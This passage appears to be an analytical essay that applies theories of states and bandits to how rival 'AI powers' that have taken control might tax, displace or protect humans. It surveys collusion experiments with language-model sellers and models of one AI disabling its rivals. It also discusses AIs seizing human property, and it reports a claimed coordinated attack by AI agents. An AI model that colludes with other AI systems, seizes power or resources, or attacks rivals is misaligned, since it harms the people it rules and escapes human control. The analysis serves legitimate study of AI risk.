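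Groups will pay only if the tax costs them less than defending themselves. If each group could keep 6 of its 10 units without a ruler, it would accept a tax of up to 40%. A secure ruler that could make 8 units a period as a warlord would need at least 42%, so no tax would satisfy both sides. Bates and colleagues add that a very high tax weakens the ruler's threat to punish people who don't pay, since punishing them would end the arrangement that makes it rich.

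Bates and colleagues use the collapse of the Soviet Union to illustrate the effect of insecurity. When competitive elections threatened officials' hold on power, some of them looted state companies and public funds. By late 1991, a third of the regions had stopped paying taxes to the central government, and businesses increasingly relied on organised crime. This fits the model, but so much else was changing that it is hard to tell how much insecurity contributed. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that they made no controlled comparisons.

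In eastern Congo, whether villagers did better with a ruler depended on which armed group ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured household welfare with an index of cattle purchases, weddings and the number of people moving into a village. Villages scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher when a local or regional militia ruled them, and about a third of a standard deviation higher under Congolese army units running their own illegal rackets. Groups with foreign ties brought no clear benefit. Armed groups might have chosen villages that were about to prosper anyway, although he found no sign of improvement before they arrived.

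Ties to the community may explain part of the difference, since nearly all village militia members shared the village chief's ethnicity. But fewer than a fifth of the army's men did, and people still seemed better off under the army. An AI power with no attachment to humans could therefore leave people better off than disorder would, if it protected them from something worse and took less than the protection was worth.

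The subjects in Bates and colleagues' model can take up arms again if the ruler breaks the agreement, which is another advantage that humans would lack under AI powers. The economists Boaz Moselle and Ben Polak studied people without that option. As Bates and colleagues summarise their work, people with no military power of their own can be worse off under a state than they would be with bandits and no state.

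## Why war made some rulers bargain with their subjects, and whether AIs would need to

Some European rulers left their subjects enough to live on and also granted them courts, assemblies and legal limits on what a king could take. Tilly traced many of these concessions to war, which suggests that rivalry between rulers can help the people they rule. Whether rivalry between powerful AIs would help humans depends on why the kings made these concessions.

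### How war led to concessions

In Tilly's account, rulers needed more money and men to fight wars, and demanded them from their subjects. Where the subjects resisted hard enough, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative bodies and courts of appeal, which later constrained what the state could do.

War was the main reason rulers asked their subjects for more money. Until the sixteenth century, the English expected their king to live off his own property and to tax them only for war. During the Napoleonic Wars, British taxes rose from 15% to 24% of national income, and Tilly notes that taxes raised for a war rarely fell back to their old level. In France, the royal debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, which was roughly eighteen years of royal revenue.

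Resistance achieved more when it included people whose help the ruler needed. Several rebellions under the Tudors changed little, and Tilly attributes the far greater impact of the English Revolution of 1640 to the gentry who joined it.

A king might accept limits on his power if doing so left him more to spend on war. Suppose he can seize 60 units a year by force, but searching for hidden grain costs him 20, which leaves 40 for his army. If he agrees to consult an assembly and respect its limits, his subjects willingly hand over 70 and collection costs only 5. Keeping his side of the agreement costs another 15, which leaves 50. In peacetime he might still prefer 40 and the freedom to rule as he likes, but he will want the 50 if a hostile neighbour can spend 45 on war.

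This king bargains because he needs what his subjects produce and finds it expensive to take by force. Olson's account of restraint requires only that he need it. Suppose better roads and informers cut the cost of seizing grain from 20 to 5. The king now gets 55 by force, more than the assembly would give him. He depends on his subjects' grain as much as before, and he may still leave them enough to plant next year, but he no longer has a reason to bargain.

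### Wars that did not lead to bargaining

In *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015), the economists Nicola Gennaioli and Hans-Joachim Voth examined when war led European rulers to build stronger tax systems. They compared the revenues of European powers between 1500 and 1800 with their success in battle. The richer side had a clearer advantage after about 1650, by which time new weapons, fortresses and standing armies had made war far more expensive. In their model, rulers of fairly united countries respond to the rising cost of war by investing in tax collection, while rulers of divided countries drop out of the competition, so war widens the gap between strong and weak states.

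Stronger tax systems did not always bring rights. Between 1615 and 1789, French kings raised enormous sums for war without calling the national assembly, the Estates General. Tilly himself describes how Prussia militarised much of German social life while trying to match the armies of larger neighbours.

Latin American governments in the nineteenth century often avoided taxing their people. In *Blood and Debt* (1997), the sociologist Miguel Centeno found that their wars generally left them with debts instead of better tax systems. They borrowed abroad, printed money and relied on customs duties, which a few officials could collect at the ports. Conquest could also pay for itself. Chile took nitrate deserts from Peru and Bolivia in the war of 1879 to 1883, and duties on nitrate exports soon supplied about half of its revenue. A government with income like that had little reason to offer landowners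 anything in return for taxes.

Twentieth-century governments could also get weapons from a patron. Tilly points out that almost any earlier European state that neglected war was likely to disappear. Clients of the United States and the Soviet Union, however, could survive on weapons from outside while they concentrated on policing and taxing their people.

Technology changed how many soldiers rulers needed. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2014) collects figures on the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. Armies grew in the nineteenth century because railways allowed governments to move and feed huge numbers of men. Mass armies became less useful in the late twentieth century, once governments could deliver explosives precisely from a distance.

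*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays on AI and political power, gives a much older example from research by McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have bronze weapons. Iron could equip much of the population, and economic inequality fell as massed infantry came to dominate battles. But the Assyrian empire also armed its soldiers with iron, and its kings boasted of flaying rebels, so a ruler who needs many soldiers doesn't necessarily treat people well.

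The studies by Gennaioli and Voth, Centeno, and Onorato and colleagues measure taxes, debts and armies, and they support the view that rulers ask less of their subjects when they can get money or force elsewhere. They don't show how often rulers who needed their subjects gave them rights in return, which is the part of Tilly's argument that matters most to humans.

### When machines do the fighting and the work

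An AI power with machine soldiers would not need to recruit anyone. It could probably also collect taxes cheaply, because it could watch every warehouse and bank account without paying informers. It would then be like the king who can seize grain for 5 units. If humans still produced most of what it lived on, it would have reason to keep them working but little reason to grant them an assembly.

AI powers might still bargain with people whose work is hard to supervise, such as the engineers mentioned earlier, who could do poor work if forced. The bargains might be as unequal as those in early modern Europe, where merchants and landowners got better terms than peasants. A few thousand chip engineers could secure generous treatment for themselves without improving anyone else's.

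Humans might lose much of their leverage before any AI power existed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that governments respond to the public largely because they need people to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, and the public can revolt. If governments replace people with AI in all these roles, those pressures weaken, even if elections continue.

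Kulveit and colleagues expect competition between states to speed up the replacement of humans by AI, since a government that relied on humans for defence or administration would risk falling behind. In Tilly's account, a European king facing a stronger neighbour had to ask more of his subjects, but a government facing a neighbour with better machines would try to rely less on its people.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises *Gradual Disempowerment* and other scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence. That assumption may be wrong, because chip factories and power grids depend on skilled workers and reasonably stable government. If people lost their livelihoods quickly enough to cause widespread unrest, AI development might stall before machines could replace those workers.

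### Whether people would be worth keeping

An AI power that did not need to bargain might still protect people if it benefited from their work. Thompson argues that even a far superior AI would value human output because of comparative advantage, the principle that it can be worth leaving a task to someone worse at it.

Suppose a person can make 1 kilogram of zinc in an hour. In an hour of computing time, an AI can make 10 kilograms or do engineering work worth 500 units. It therefore gives up 50 units of engineering for each kilogram it makes. The AI does better to leave the zinc to people, and an hour of their work is worth up to 50 units to it. Thompson thinks this creates the tax base that would give an AI a stake in human welfare.

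His argument depends on computing time staying scarce. Suppose the AI can build and run an extra machine for 3 units an hour, and the machine also makes 10 kilograms of zinc an hour. Zinc now costs the AI only 0.3 units a kilogram, with no loss of engineering time, so an hour of human work is worth at most 0.3 units. The AI still gains from buying human zinc for less than that, but if a person needs 1 unit an hour to stay alive, making zinc won't pay for their food. Comparative advantage means two parties can gain by trading, but it doesn't guarantee that each will earn enough to live on.

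People also take up land, water and energy that machines could use. Suppose a person makes 100 units a year, needs 40 to live, and uses resources that would yield the AI power 50 a year if machines used them instead. The AI power can take at most 60 from this person, which is 10 more than it would get from the machines. If the person's output falls to 80, the AI power can take at most 40, which is 10 less than it would get from the machines.

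| Situation | Product | Upkeep | Value of the resources to machines | Gain from keeping the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Competition from machines makes human work less valuable | 80 | 40 | 50 | −10 |
| Machines make better use of land and energy | 100 | 40 | 65 | −5 |
| Human work loses value, but food becomes cheaper too | 80 | 15 | 50 | 15 |
| Human work loses value, and people move to land machines hardly want | 80 | 40 | 10 | 30 |

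Even people who remain just as good at their jobs can stop being worth keeping if machines can make better use of the land they live on. An arms race between AI powers could cause this by making land and electricity more valuable. But progress might save people by making food and housing cheap, or they might survive in places that machines have little use for. The table assumes that they would produce as much there, which is a generous assumption.

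Even at the starting point, the AI has to take nearly everything a person produces beyond bare survival to do better than it would with machines. If it leaves the person 15 of those units so that they will work willingly, it collects only 45, less than the 50 it could get from machines. Having to match a rival's better offer would have the same effect. When a ruler gains this little from keeping people, their power to demand more could leave them with no ruler willing to keep them.

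An AI power might not remove people as soon as keeping them became unprofitable. If clearing someone off the land costs 100 units and then saves 5 a year, the AI needs twenty years to recover the expense. An AI that expected to lose the territory within ten years would leave them there. Expecting to lose territory could therefore discourage a ruler from replacing its subjects, even though it also encourages the ruler to rob them.

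### Wages below subsistence

In the chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) covered by the online reading guide *Superintelligence 17*, Bostrom imagines that cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly in a world with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages then fall to about the price of the substitutes, perhaps below what a person needs to live, and capital, including AI, earns all the income. Bostrom compares workers to horses, which became more useful when people invented better ploughs and carriages, until tractors and cars replaced them.

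Matthew Barnett, whose work Drago and Laine summarise, explains several ways wages could fall that far. If AI adds an enormous number of workers while factories and equipment grow more slowly, an extra worker, human or AI, adds little output. A shortage of land could also limit production, and landowners would then collect most of the gains. And an AI might cost less to run than a human costs to feed, so competition would push pay below what a person needs to live on.

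*Superintelligence 17* quotes Tyler Cowen, who expects machines to keep creating demand for some kinds of human work. He describes a doctor who seemed to him to work largely as a friend, persuader and motivational coach. He thinks wealthy people would pay for such personal services, and that those who provided them would earn a fair amount.

Cowen's argument could hold even if machines became better than humans at every task, because some people would still prefer to hire a human. But they would need money to do so. If AI powers took most of what people owned, few could afford a personal coach, and an AI that didn't care about human company would have no reason to pay for one.

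### Governments that do not need taxpayers

Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their income from something other than their people's work, usually oil. Drago and Laine argue that labour-replacing AI would give governments and companies similar incentives. A government that taxes workers gains from educating them and keeping them healthy, but one that lives on revenue from AI gains much less and could fall behind rival states if it spent that revenue on its citizens.

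Equatorial Guinea illustrates the danger. One autocrat has ruled it since the 1970s, and its resource income per head between 1995 and 2014 was about the same as Oman's, slightly over $8,000 a year. Drago and Laine quote figures from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog showing that Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell from 263 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 109 in 2010, while Oman's child mortality fell from 159 to 9 over the same period.

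Their example of the Democratic Republic of the Congo is less convincing. The country has untapped minerals worth an estimated $24 trillion, yet about 73% of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Minerals still in the ground give a government no income, and decades of war could explain much of the poverty. In *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) overstate the pattern when they write that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe given Oman's health figures alone.

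Norway is the best-known exception. Its oil fund holds over $1.7 trillion, more than $300,000 per person, and its people are among the healthiest and best educated in the world. Drago and Laine reply that Norway had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil, and that few countries could build these quickly. Norway still shows that institutions can keep a government working for people whose taxes it doesn't need. But Norwegians can vote their government out, which nobody could do to an AI power.

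Oman never had that protection. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil money spend it on the public when they face a serious threat of revolt. Drago and Laine answer that a ruler can stop being generous once the threat has passed, and that advanced AI would let governments detect plots early and defeat uprisings with drones.

Rivalry between AI powers could make human revolts harder to suppress. Oman's main revolt, in the southern region of Dhofar, lasted as long as it did partly because neighbouring South Yemen supported it. An AI power might likewise arm humans in a rival's territory or pay them to sabotage the rival's equipment, which would give the rival a reason to keep them content. Humans would matter only if they could do something the attacker's own machines could not. The rival might also decide that removing them was safer than winning them over.

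### How the tax base would move

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, examine how a government could raise money as AI took over the economy. Governments in rich countries rely mainly on taxing what people earn from work. As AI replaced workers, they would have to rely more on taxing what people spend. If AI systems then used a growing share of output for their own purposes, taxes on human spending would miss most of the economy, and governments would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly.

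To see why taxes on work would fade, let *α* be the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, such as machines and buildings. Let *ε* measure how strongly people reduce their work when the tax on it rises. With the stock of capital held fixed, the tax rate that raises the most from workers is

1/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

and it raises a share of total output equal to

(1 − *α*)/(1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

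With *ε* at 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Share of income going to capital | Rate that raises the most | Revenue as a share of output | Left to workers as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 75% | 50% | 17% |
| 90% | 95% | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 1% | 0.005% |

The most profitable tax rate on people's earnings rises as their work contributes less to the economy. A very high tax makes people work fewer hours, which shrinks the whole economy when they do most of the work but barely reduces output when machines do nearly everything. In the second case, the ruler loses little by taking almost all of what people earn. Korinek and Lockwood consider a government that returns the revenue to its people. By the same formula, a selfish AI power would have less reason for restraint as human work became a smaller part of its income.

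However, Korinek and Lockwood note that transformative AI could increase output so much that people's earnings rise even as their share of it falls. In the table, if output had grown a hundredfold by the time 90% of income went to capital, workers would keep nearly three times as much as they did when capital's share was one third. They would be better off if food and housing had not become more expensive and the AI powers had no better use for the space workers occupied.

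For the last stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine an AI that owns all the capital and doesn't contribute to human consumption. A government taxes what the AI has left after its own spending, and must decide how much to take now and how much to leave so the AI's capital can grow. In their simplest model, the best rate is about 4% a year, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. A more patient population would take less each year and let the capital grow faster.

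Humans are the stationary bandits in this model, and the AI is their tax base. Whether humans benefit therefore depends on who has the power to collect. In the model, an AI with its own aims pays whatever the government demands, but an AI power could, by definition, refuse. The calculation could still guide a government that kept control of its AI systems, or an AI that wanted to support humans and had to decide how much of its income to reinvest.

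### What else people might hold

Human work still has considerable value in 2026. Irwin and colleagues consider it an open question whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They cite *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found a 16% relative decline in employment among young American workers in the jobs most exposed to AI, while employment among experienced workers held steady. This fits the prediction in *The Intelligence Curse* that companies would stop hiring junior staff before dismissing senior ones, but it doesn't show that senior staff will lose their jobs too.

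Workers can also keep their jobs and still lose bargaining power. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose rapidly while real wages stagnated. If AI had a similar effect, low unemployment could hide a decline in people's ability to demand a share of the gains.

Physical work may stay valuable for longer than office work. AI systems need people to build power lines, repair cooling equipment and run chip factories, and Drago and Laine expect robots to arrive later than AI that can do most intellectual work. These workers would have leverage until machines could build and repair the equipment they run on. Their leverage would be greatest before any AI power existed, since people could still punish an AI that technicians could shut down by walking out.

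Legal ownership could support people who had no work. Bostrom expected humans who owned capital to become very wealthy, and Korinek and Lockwood discuss spreading ownership in advance through public investment funds or shares for everyone. These rights would last only as long as someone enforced them. AI powers might respect human property if they relied on the same laws with each other and worried that robbing humans would weaken those laws. But they could probably deny humans the laws' protection without much trouble. European settlers in North America, for example, enforced each other's land titles while taking land from the people who already lived there.

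Human consent may have some value of its own. Kulveit and colleagues note that even basic functions such as collecting taxes rely on people complying without being constantly coerced. An AI power that could easily watch and coerce everyone would need less of this cooperation. Its authority might depend more on recognition by other AI powers. Tilly adopted a similar view of human governments from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that a ruler's legitimacy depends less on the people it rules than on other holders of power. Human consent would then matter as long as other AI powers cared whether a ruler had it, perhaps because they used it to decide which claims to territory to accept.

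An AI that cared about people might support them even when they cost more than they produced. If it valued a person's survival at 15 units a year, it would accept a yearly loss of 10. Whether it could keep this up would depend partly on how many rivals it had. In the earlier contest for a prize of 100, each of two rivals had 25 units left after paying for its forces, so it could spend 10 a year on human welfare without cutting its defences. If there were ten rivals, each would have only 1 unit left and would have to take the other 9 from its forces.

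## Whether rival AIs would collude, or one would defeat the rest

When rivalry between rulers protects their subjects, the protection lasts only as long as the rivalry. The rivalry can end when one ruler defeats the rest, or when the rulers agree to stay out of each other's territory. El Salvador's two main gangs made such an agreement in 2016, and one company's records show what happened to the people who paid them.

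### A pact between two gangs

In 2015 El Salvador had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world. Two gangs, MS-13 and Barrio 18, fought over areas where they could extort money from businesses. On 26 March 2016 their leaders announced that neither gang would invade the other's territory or attack its members. A committee of twelve met to settle disputes over boundaries. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one gang representative said. The national homicide rate fell by nearly half over the next three months and stayed near that level until 2019.

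*Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2024) examines how the pact affected extortion, using the records of a wholesaler that delivers groceries and medicines to almost the whole country. Before making a delivery in gang territory, a driver would meet a gang member and phone the company's security team, which confirmed the amount and wrote it down. The team recorded 51,576 payments between 2012 and 2019, averaging about $8 each. Drivers had to pay whichever gang controlled the street.

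Brown and colleagues compared municipalities where both gangs had been killing people with those where one gang committed nearly all the gang murders. The second group had little competition for the pact to end, and gang killings there hardly changed. Where the gangs had competed, extortion payments rose by 20% to 25% relative to the other municipalities. They rose by 35% in the more developed places and showed no clear change in the less developed ones. The gangs collected about as often as before but demanded more each time.

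Before the pact, extortion was higher where the gangs competed, probably because they fought hardest over the most valuable areas. Comparing places at that time would therefore have wrongly suggested that competition increased extortion.

Brown and colleagues think peace raised extortion because each gang had a limited number of members, and fighting had taken them away from collecting. Arrests of gang members for making threats increased after the pact. Payments took about four months to show a clear rise, which also suggests that the gangs needed time to move members from fighting to collecting.

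In the earlier tax example, the ruler's best rate is 50%. If war makes collection harder and adds a cost of 20*t*, where *t* is the tax rate, the best rate falls to 40%.

| | Rate | Output | Ruler's take | Cost of collecting during war | Left to subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40% | 60 | 24 | 8 | 36 |
| Pact | 50% | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Subjects lose 11 units a year to the pact. They are still better off with it if they had been losing more than that to the fighting.

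Salvadorans gained a great deal from the fall in murders, but Brown and colleagues estimate that the pact raised the retail price of medicines by 8%, and that hospital visits for chronic illnesses that patients may control with medicine rose by 9%. The wholesaler's extra payments alone seem too small to explain the price rise. An average trip delivered goods worth about $3,500 and cost about $16 in extortion, so a 20% rise in extortion would add only about 0.1% to the value of the goods. The gangs may have raised their demands on pharmacies too. Brown and colleagues also warn that truces can help gangs entrench themselves, which a few years of data would not fully capture.

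In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, by contrast, fighting between lords does not reduce what each lord takes from a peasant. AI powers might be more like those lords than the gangs. An AI power with chips to spare could run more copies of itself, so that some collected taxes while others fought. War would then give its subjects little relief, and a pact would have less effect on what it took from them. If chips were scarce, fighting might distract it, as it seems to have distracted the gangs.

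### When sharing the proceeds helps subjects

A pact can also replace violence, which is worse than competition. *The economics of violence in natural states* (van Besouw, Ansink and van Bavel, 2016) builds on the idea that most societies have kept order by giving people who could raise armies tax revenue, monopolies or rights to natural resources. In return, these people respect one another's privileges.

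In the model, each armed leader can join a coalition or become a warlord. The coalition sets a tax as Olson's stationary bandit would, while a warlord takes whatever he can reach because he is too unsure of the future to hold back. Producers cannot defend themselves against either, and humans facing AI powers are in the same position.

For a coalition of *e* members facing *w* warlords, suppose the share of output under its control is

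*θ*√*e* / (*θ*√*e* + √*w*)

Here *θ* is the fighting advantage that coalition members gain by working together. Suppose there are 20 armed leaders, subjects produce 100 units, and the coalition taxes half of what it controls. Leaders switch sides until members and warlords earn the same.

| Advantage from cooperating (*θ*) | Coalition members | Warlords | Output the coalition controls | Income of each leader | Left to subjects |
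|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 33 | 4.2 | 17 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 89 | 2.8 | 44 |

When cooperation brings no advantage in fighting, most leaders prefer to be warlords, and subjects keep only 17 units. When the advantage is large, most leaders join the coalition, and subjects keep 44. The example holds output fixed, but in the full model people work less when they expect to lose more, so warlords also reduce output.

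In van Besouw and colleagues' model, large coalitions tend to form in unproductive societies and charge high taxes. More productive societies pay lower taxes but have more warlords.

Whether a pact helps subjects therefore depends on what their rulers would otherwise do. In the earlier example of displacement, a ruler taking 3 of its subjects' 10 units would steal everything if it had a 20% chance each year of losing those subjects to a rival. A pact that removed this risk would prevent the theft. But if the pact also ended competition for subjects, the ruler might raise its take to 8, leaving them a dependable 2 units a year.

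### Borders as a cartel

Acharya and Lee (2018), in *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System*, argue that modern states keep a pact of their own. They see borders as the terms of a cartel, in which sellers agree not to compete so that each can charge more. In 2000, only 1.6% of the world's land was claimed by more than one state.

Their model has two rulers at opposite ends of a line, selling services such as protection and courts to the people who live between them. The farther away someone lives, the more it costs to serve them. People stay where they are but can choose which ruler to pay. Suppose the services are worth 10 units to each person, and serving someone near the middle costs ruler A 4 units and ruler B 6. B cannot profitably charge less than 6, so A charges 6 and the person keeps 4. Someone who lives next to A might cost B 12 to serve, so A can charge that person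 the full 10. Competition therefore helps only people whom both rulers can serve for less than 10. If the rulers agree on a border and stop competing, they can charge everyone 10.

No court has to enforce the agreement, because a ruler who breaks it brings competition back. Suppose A would lose 10 units a period under competition and B would lose 30. In this model, A can cheat by secretly selling to B's border subjects, which gains it the same 30 that B would lose under competition. A gains this only once, but then loses 10 in every later period. It keeps to the agreement if its discount factor is at least 30/(10 + 30), or 0.75. If each ruler would lose 20, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough, so pacts are easiest to keep when both sides benefit about equally.

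A patient ruler therefore has reason to spare its subjects, but also reason to keep a pact that lets it charge them more. The risk of being displaced can remove both reasons. With a discount factor of 0.95, A would break this pact once that risk passed about 21% a year.

Acharya and Lee's main historical case is the border between England and Scotland, where powerful families long played the two crowns off against each other. Both crowns claimed a strip known as the debatable lands. Its leading family, the Armstrongs, had 3,000 armed men in 1528 and stole cattle on each side of the border to sell on the other. In 1552 a commission of two Englishmen, two Scots and the French ambassador drew a line through the area, and over the following decades both governments brought the border families under control. According to one English diplomatic letter, the division was more likely to go ahead the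 less the borderers knew about it.

The families lost their independence, but poorer people may have gained, since the Scottish council had complained that thieves from the debatable lands plundered and murdered the poor. The case fits the theory imperfectly because the final campaign to disarm the families came after 1603, when one king ruled both countries and had no rival to collude with.

In one extension of the model, strong states leave weak neighbours alone because seizing one might wreck their agreements with everyone else. A weak AI power that cared about humans might survive for the same reason. In another extension, existing rulers share an interest in keeping new ones out. AI powers in a cartel would likewise have reason to suppress any newcomer that offered people better terms, including one that humans had built to protect themselves.

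Even a working cartel might not prevent war. In a further extension of the model, rulers sometimes fight when one claims that its costs of governing have changed and the other cannot check this. They can restore the agreement afterwards, but people near the border would have endured the fighting.

### Whether AI powers could keep prices up

In the earlier price example, two AI powers undercut each other until their take only covered the cost of protection. If they looked further ahead, both might hold the take at 10. Each would then earn half the total profit in every period. By undercutting, either could earn almost all of it once, and then nothing after the other responded. Holding the take at 10 is at least as profitable as undercutting if the discount factor is 0.5 or higher. With *n* equal powers, the minimum is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Very patient AIs could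 therefore collude in fairly large groups if each quickly noticed when another undercut it.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models act as sellers in a simulated market, setting prices over many rounds. Most of the sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. The sellers saw their own sales and profits but not the formula that determined demand. Keppo and colleagues made a seller patient or short-sighted by telling it how far ahead to look when maximising profit.

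| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | About 0% |
| Two patient | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to data | 7% |
| Two patient, one a larger model | 21% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

The patient sellers often said they set their prices to avoid a price war. Collusion mostly broke down with five sellers, although in theory five patient sellers can sustain it. A difference in model size hardly affected collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with a simpler learning algorithm kept prices within 2% to 8% of the competitive level, apparently because neither could interpret the other's signals. AI powers of unequal strength might therefore collude more easily than ones that reason in very different ways.

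Other language models have divided markets between them, which is closer to rulers dividing territory. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues with two firms that could each make two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. The firms could not communicate, yet in all ten runs with these costs each ended up with almost the whole market for the good it made more cheaply. Ordinary competition would also have led to some specialisation, but the firm with the higher cost would still have supplied about 36% of each good.

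Language models do not always profit from colluding. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers run by GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often earned less when they colluded more. Oversight reduced collusion, though sellers under urgent pressure kept coordinating their prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews earlier work in which small, harmless-looking changes to agents' instructions altered how much they colluded.

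These agents could set prices or choose what to produce, but they could not seize a customer or attack a competitor. AI powers could do both, and no competition authority would restrain them. They might also negotiate openly, which should make collusion easier than it was for firms that could not communicate. The experiments make it plausible that rival AIs would stop undercutting each other without an explicit agreement, but they are much weaker evidence about whether armed AIs would respect a border.

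In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to the research group METR, but copies of one developer's agents that pursue the same ends are not rivals.

### Whether AI powers would rob humans together

A more hopeful argument is that AI powers would find it hard to agree to rob humans. They would need an exception to the property rules they relied on with each other, and all of them would have to trust that it didn't weaken those rules. It might be hard to know where the exception would stop. If humans lost their property because they were old-fashioned and unproductive, an AI that newer models had overtaken might later lose its property for the same reason.

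If ten AI powers own 200 units each and humans own 100 in total, each AI would gain 10 units by seizing everything humans have and sharing it equally. The theft isn't worthwhile for an AI if it raises the chance of later losing its own 200 units by more than 5 percentage points. If humans owned only 10 units, an added risk of more than 0.5 percentage points would be enough to deter it. On this argument, people would be safer if they owned little that AIs wanted, whereas Olson's theory favours people who produce a lot.

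There are good reasons to doubt that this would protect people for long. The line between humans and machines is fairly clear, so AI powers might trust each other not to extend the exception. Very capable AIs might also foresee whether the precedent would endanger them. And the argument assumes that AI powers coordinate well enough to enforce common rules but not well enough to change them. That is possible, since keeping an existing rule is often easier than agreeing on a new one, but human safety would then depend on coordination staying within that narrow range.

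If AI powers had divided the world into territories, they might not need to agree on anything to rob humans, since each could do so in its own territory without touching another AI's property. After El Salvador's gangs agreed to respect boundaries, each could charge people in its own territory more. The case for shared rules is stronger where human property crosses borders. If a human-owned company owed money to a foreign AI power, for example, that power would have a reason to object to the company being seized, because it might not be repaid.

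### When one AI defeats the rest

One AI might win before any pact had formed. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race between the first AI able to attack its rivals and the second AI to reach that stage. An attack in their model permanently disables any rival that has not yet put up a defence. Three lengths of time decide the outcome:

- Attack time is how long the first AI needs to plan and carry out its attack.
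- Defence time is how long the second AI needs to protect itself.
- Lag time is how far the second AI is behind the first.

The first AI wins if

attack time < lag time + defence time

How long an AI takes to become capable of attack or defence makes no difference, because the model assumes it is the same for both. To allow for uncertainty, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give each quantity an average and a spread and calculate the chance that the first AI wins. Reading their figures as days gives the following two cases.

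| Average lag | Average attack time | Average defence time | Chance that one AI wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | About 1 |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | About 0.003 |

In the first case, the attack ends long before the second AI can begin to defend itself. In the second, the defender is ready after about 18 days, and the attack takes about 30. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and the result is very sensitive to them. If attack time in the second case averaged 22 days instead of 30, with the same spread, the chance of a single winner would be about 18%, and if it averaged 18 days, the chance would be 50%.

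Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think that attacks may well be quicker than defences, at least at first. If a computer system has 100 equally obscure flaws and each side finds one at random, there is only a 1% chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found. But a defender that finds and fixes 95 of them will usually stop an attacker that knows only one. Large investments in security could therefore shift the advantage to the defender.

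An AI that could win might still decide not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 40. It would attack if its chance of success were above one third. If its rivals could punish a failed attack severely enough to reduce its value to 0, the chance would have to be above 60%. An AI that had nothing to lose from failure would attack at almost any odds.

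More rivals also make it less likely that one AI will defeat all the others. If the outcomes are independent, an AI with an 80% chance of defeating each opponent has a 41% chance of defeating all four and an 11% chance of defeating all ten. The outcomes may not be independent, since several opponents could run software with the same flaw. An AI that isn't sure it is ahead has a further reason to defend itself before attacking, because a stronger rival it hasn't detected might already be preparing to attack.

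### What a lead is worth

In 2026, AI developers often catch up with one another's best public models within months, but the gaps between releases don't show whether one AI could get far enough ahead to win a war. The lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model is the time between when one AI can start preparing an attack and when its rival can start preparing a defence. Developers may use a system privately for months before releasing it, or hold it back for safety reasons, so a company whose public model is six months behind could have an equally capable model in its own data centre.

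Even if the true lag were known, its importance would depend on how long an attack takes and how long the defender needs to respond. A 90-day lag is ample for an attack that takes a week, but no use for one that takes two years if the defender needs only a month.

The lead could also grow. If an AI doubled its capability every month by improving itself, it would be 64 times as capable as a rival just starting the same process six months later. If it doubled every year, it would be only about 1.4 times as capable. If each round of improvement required months of training or new chip factories, rivals would have more time to respond.

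A leader's rivals might also respond together. A leader with 40% of the world's military strength could beat any one of three rivals with 20% each, but the three together would be stronger. The leader might attack before they joined forces, or offer one of them a share of the others' territory. If the coalition held, it's possible that neither side could win, and the rivalry could last a very long time.

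That would preserve competition that might benefit humans, but it could also mean lasting war. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein feared such a war even though they judged several AIs safer than one, and they accept that a high enough risk of it would make a single AI the better gamble. They give a single AI a one in ten chance of being friendly. If humans had a 40% chance of doing well among several AIs at peace and no chance in a lasting war, several AIs would be the better bet as long as the chance of lasting war was below 75%. If peace gave humans only a 12% chance, even a 17% chance of war would be too high.

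If none of the AIs cared about humans, there would be no friendly AI to influence the outcome on their behalf. A single winner would not risk being displaced by a rival, so it would have more reason to look after subjects whose output it wanted, but those subjects could not turn to another ruler.
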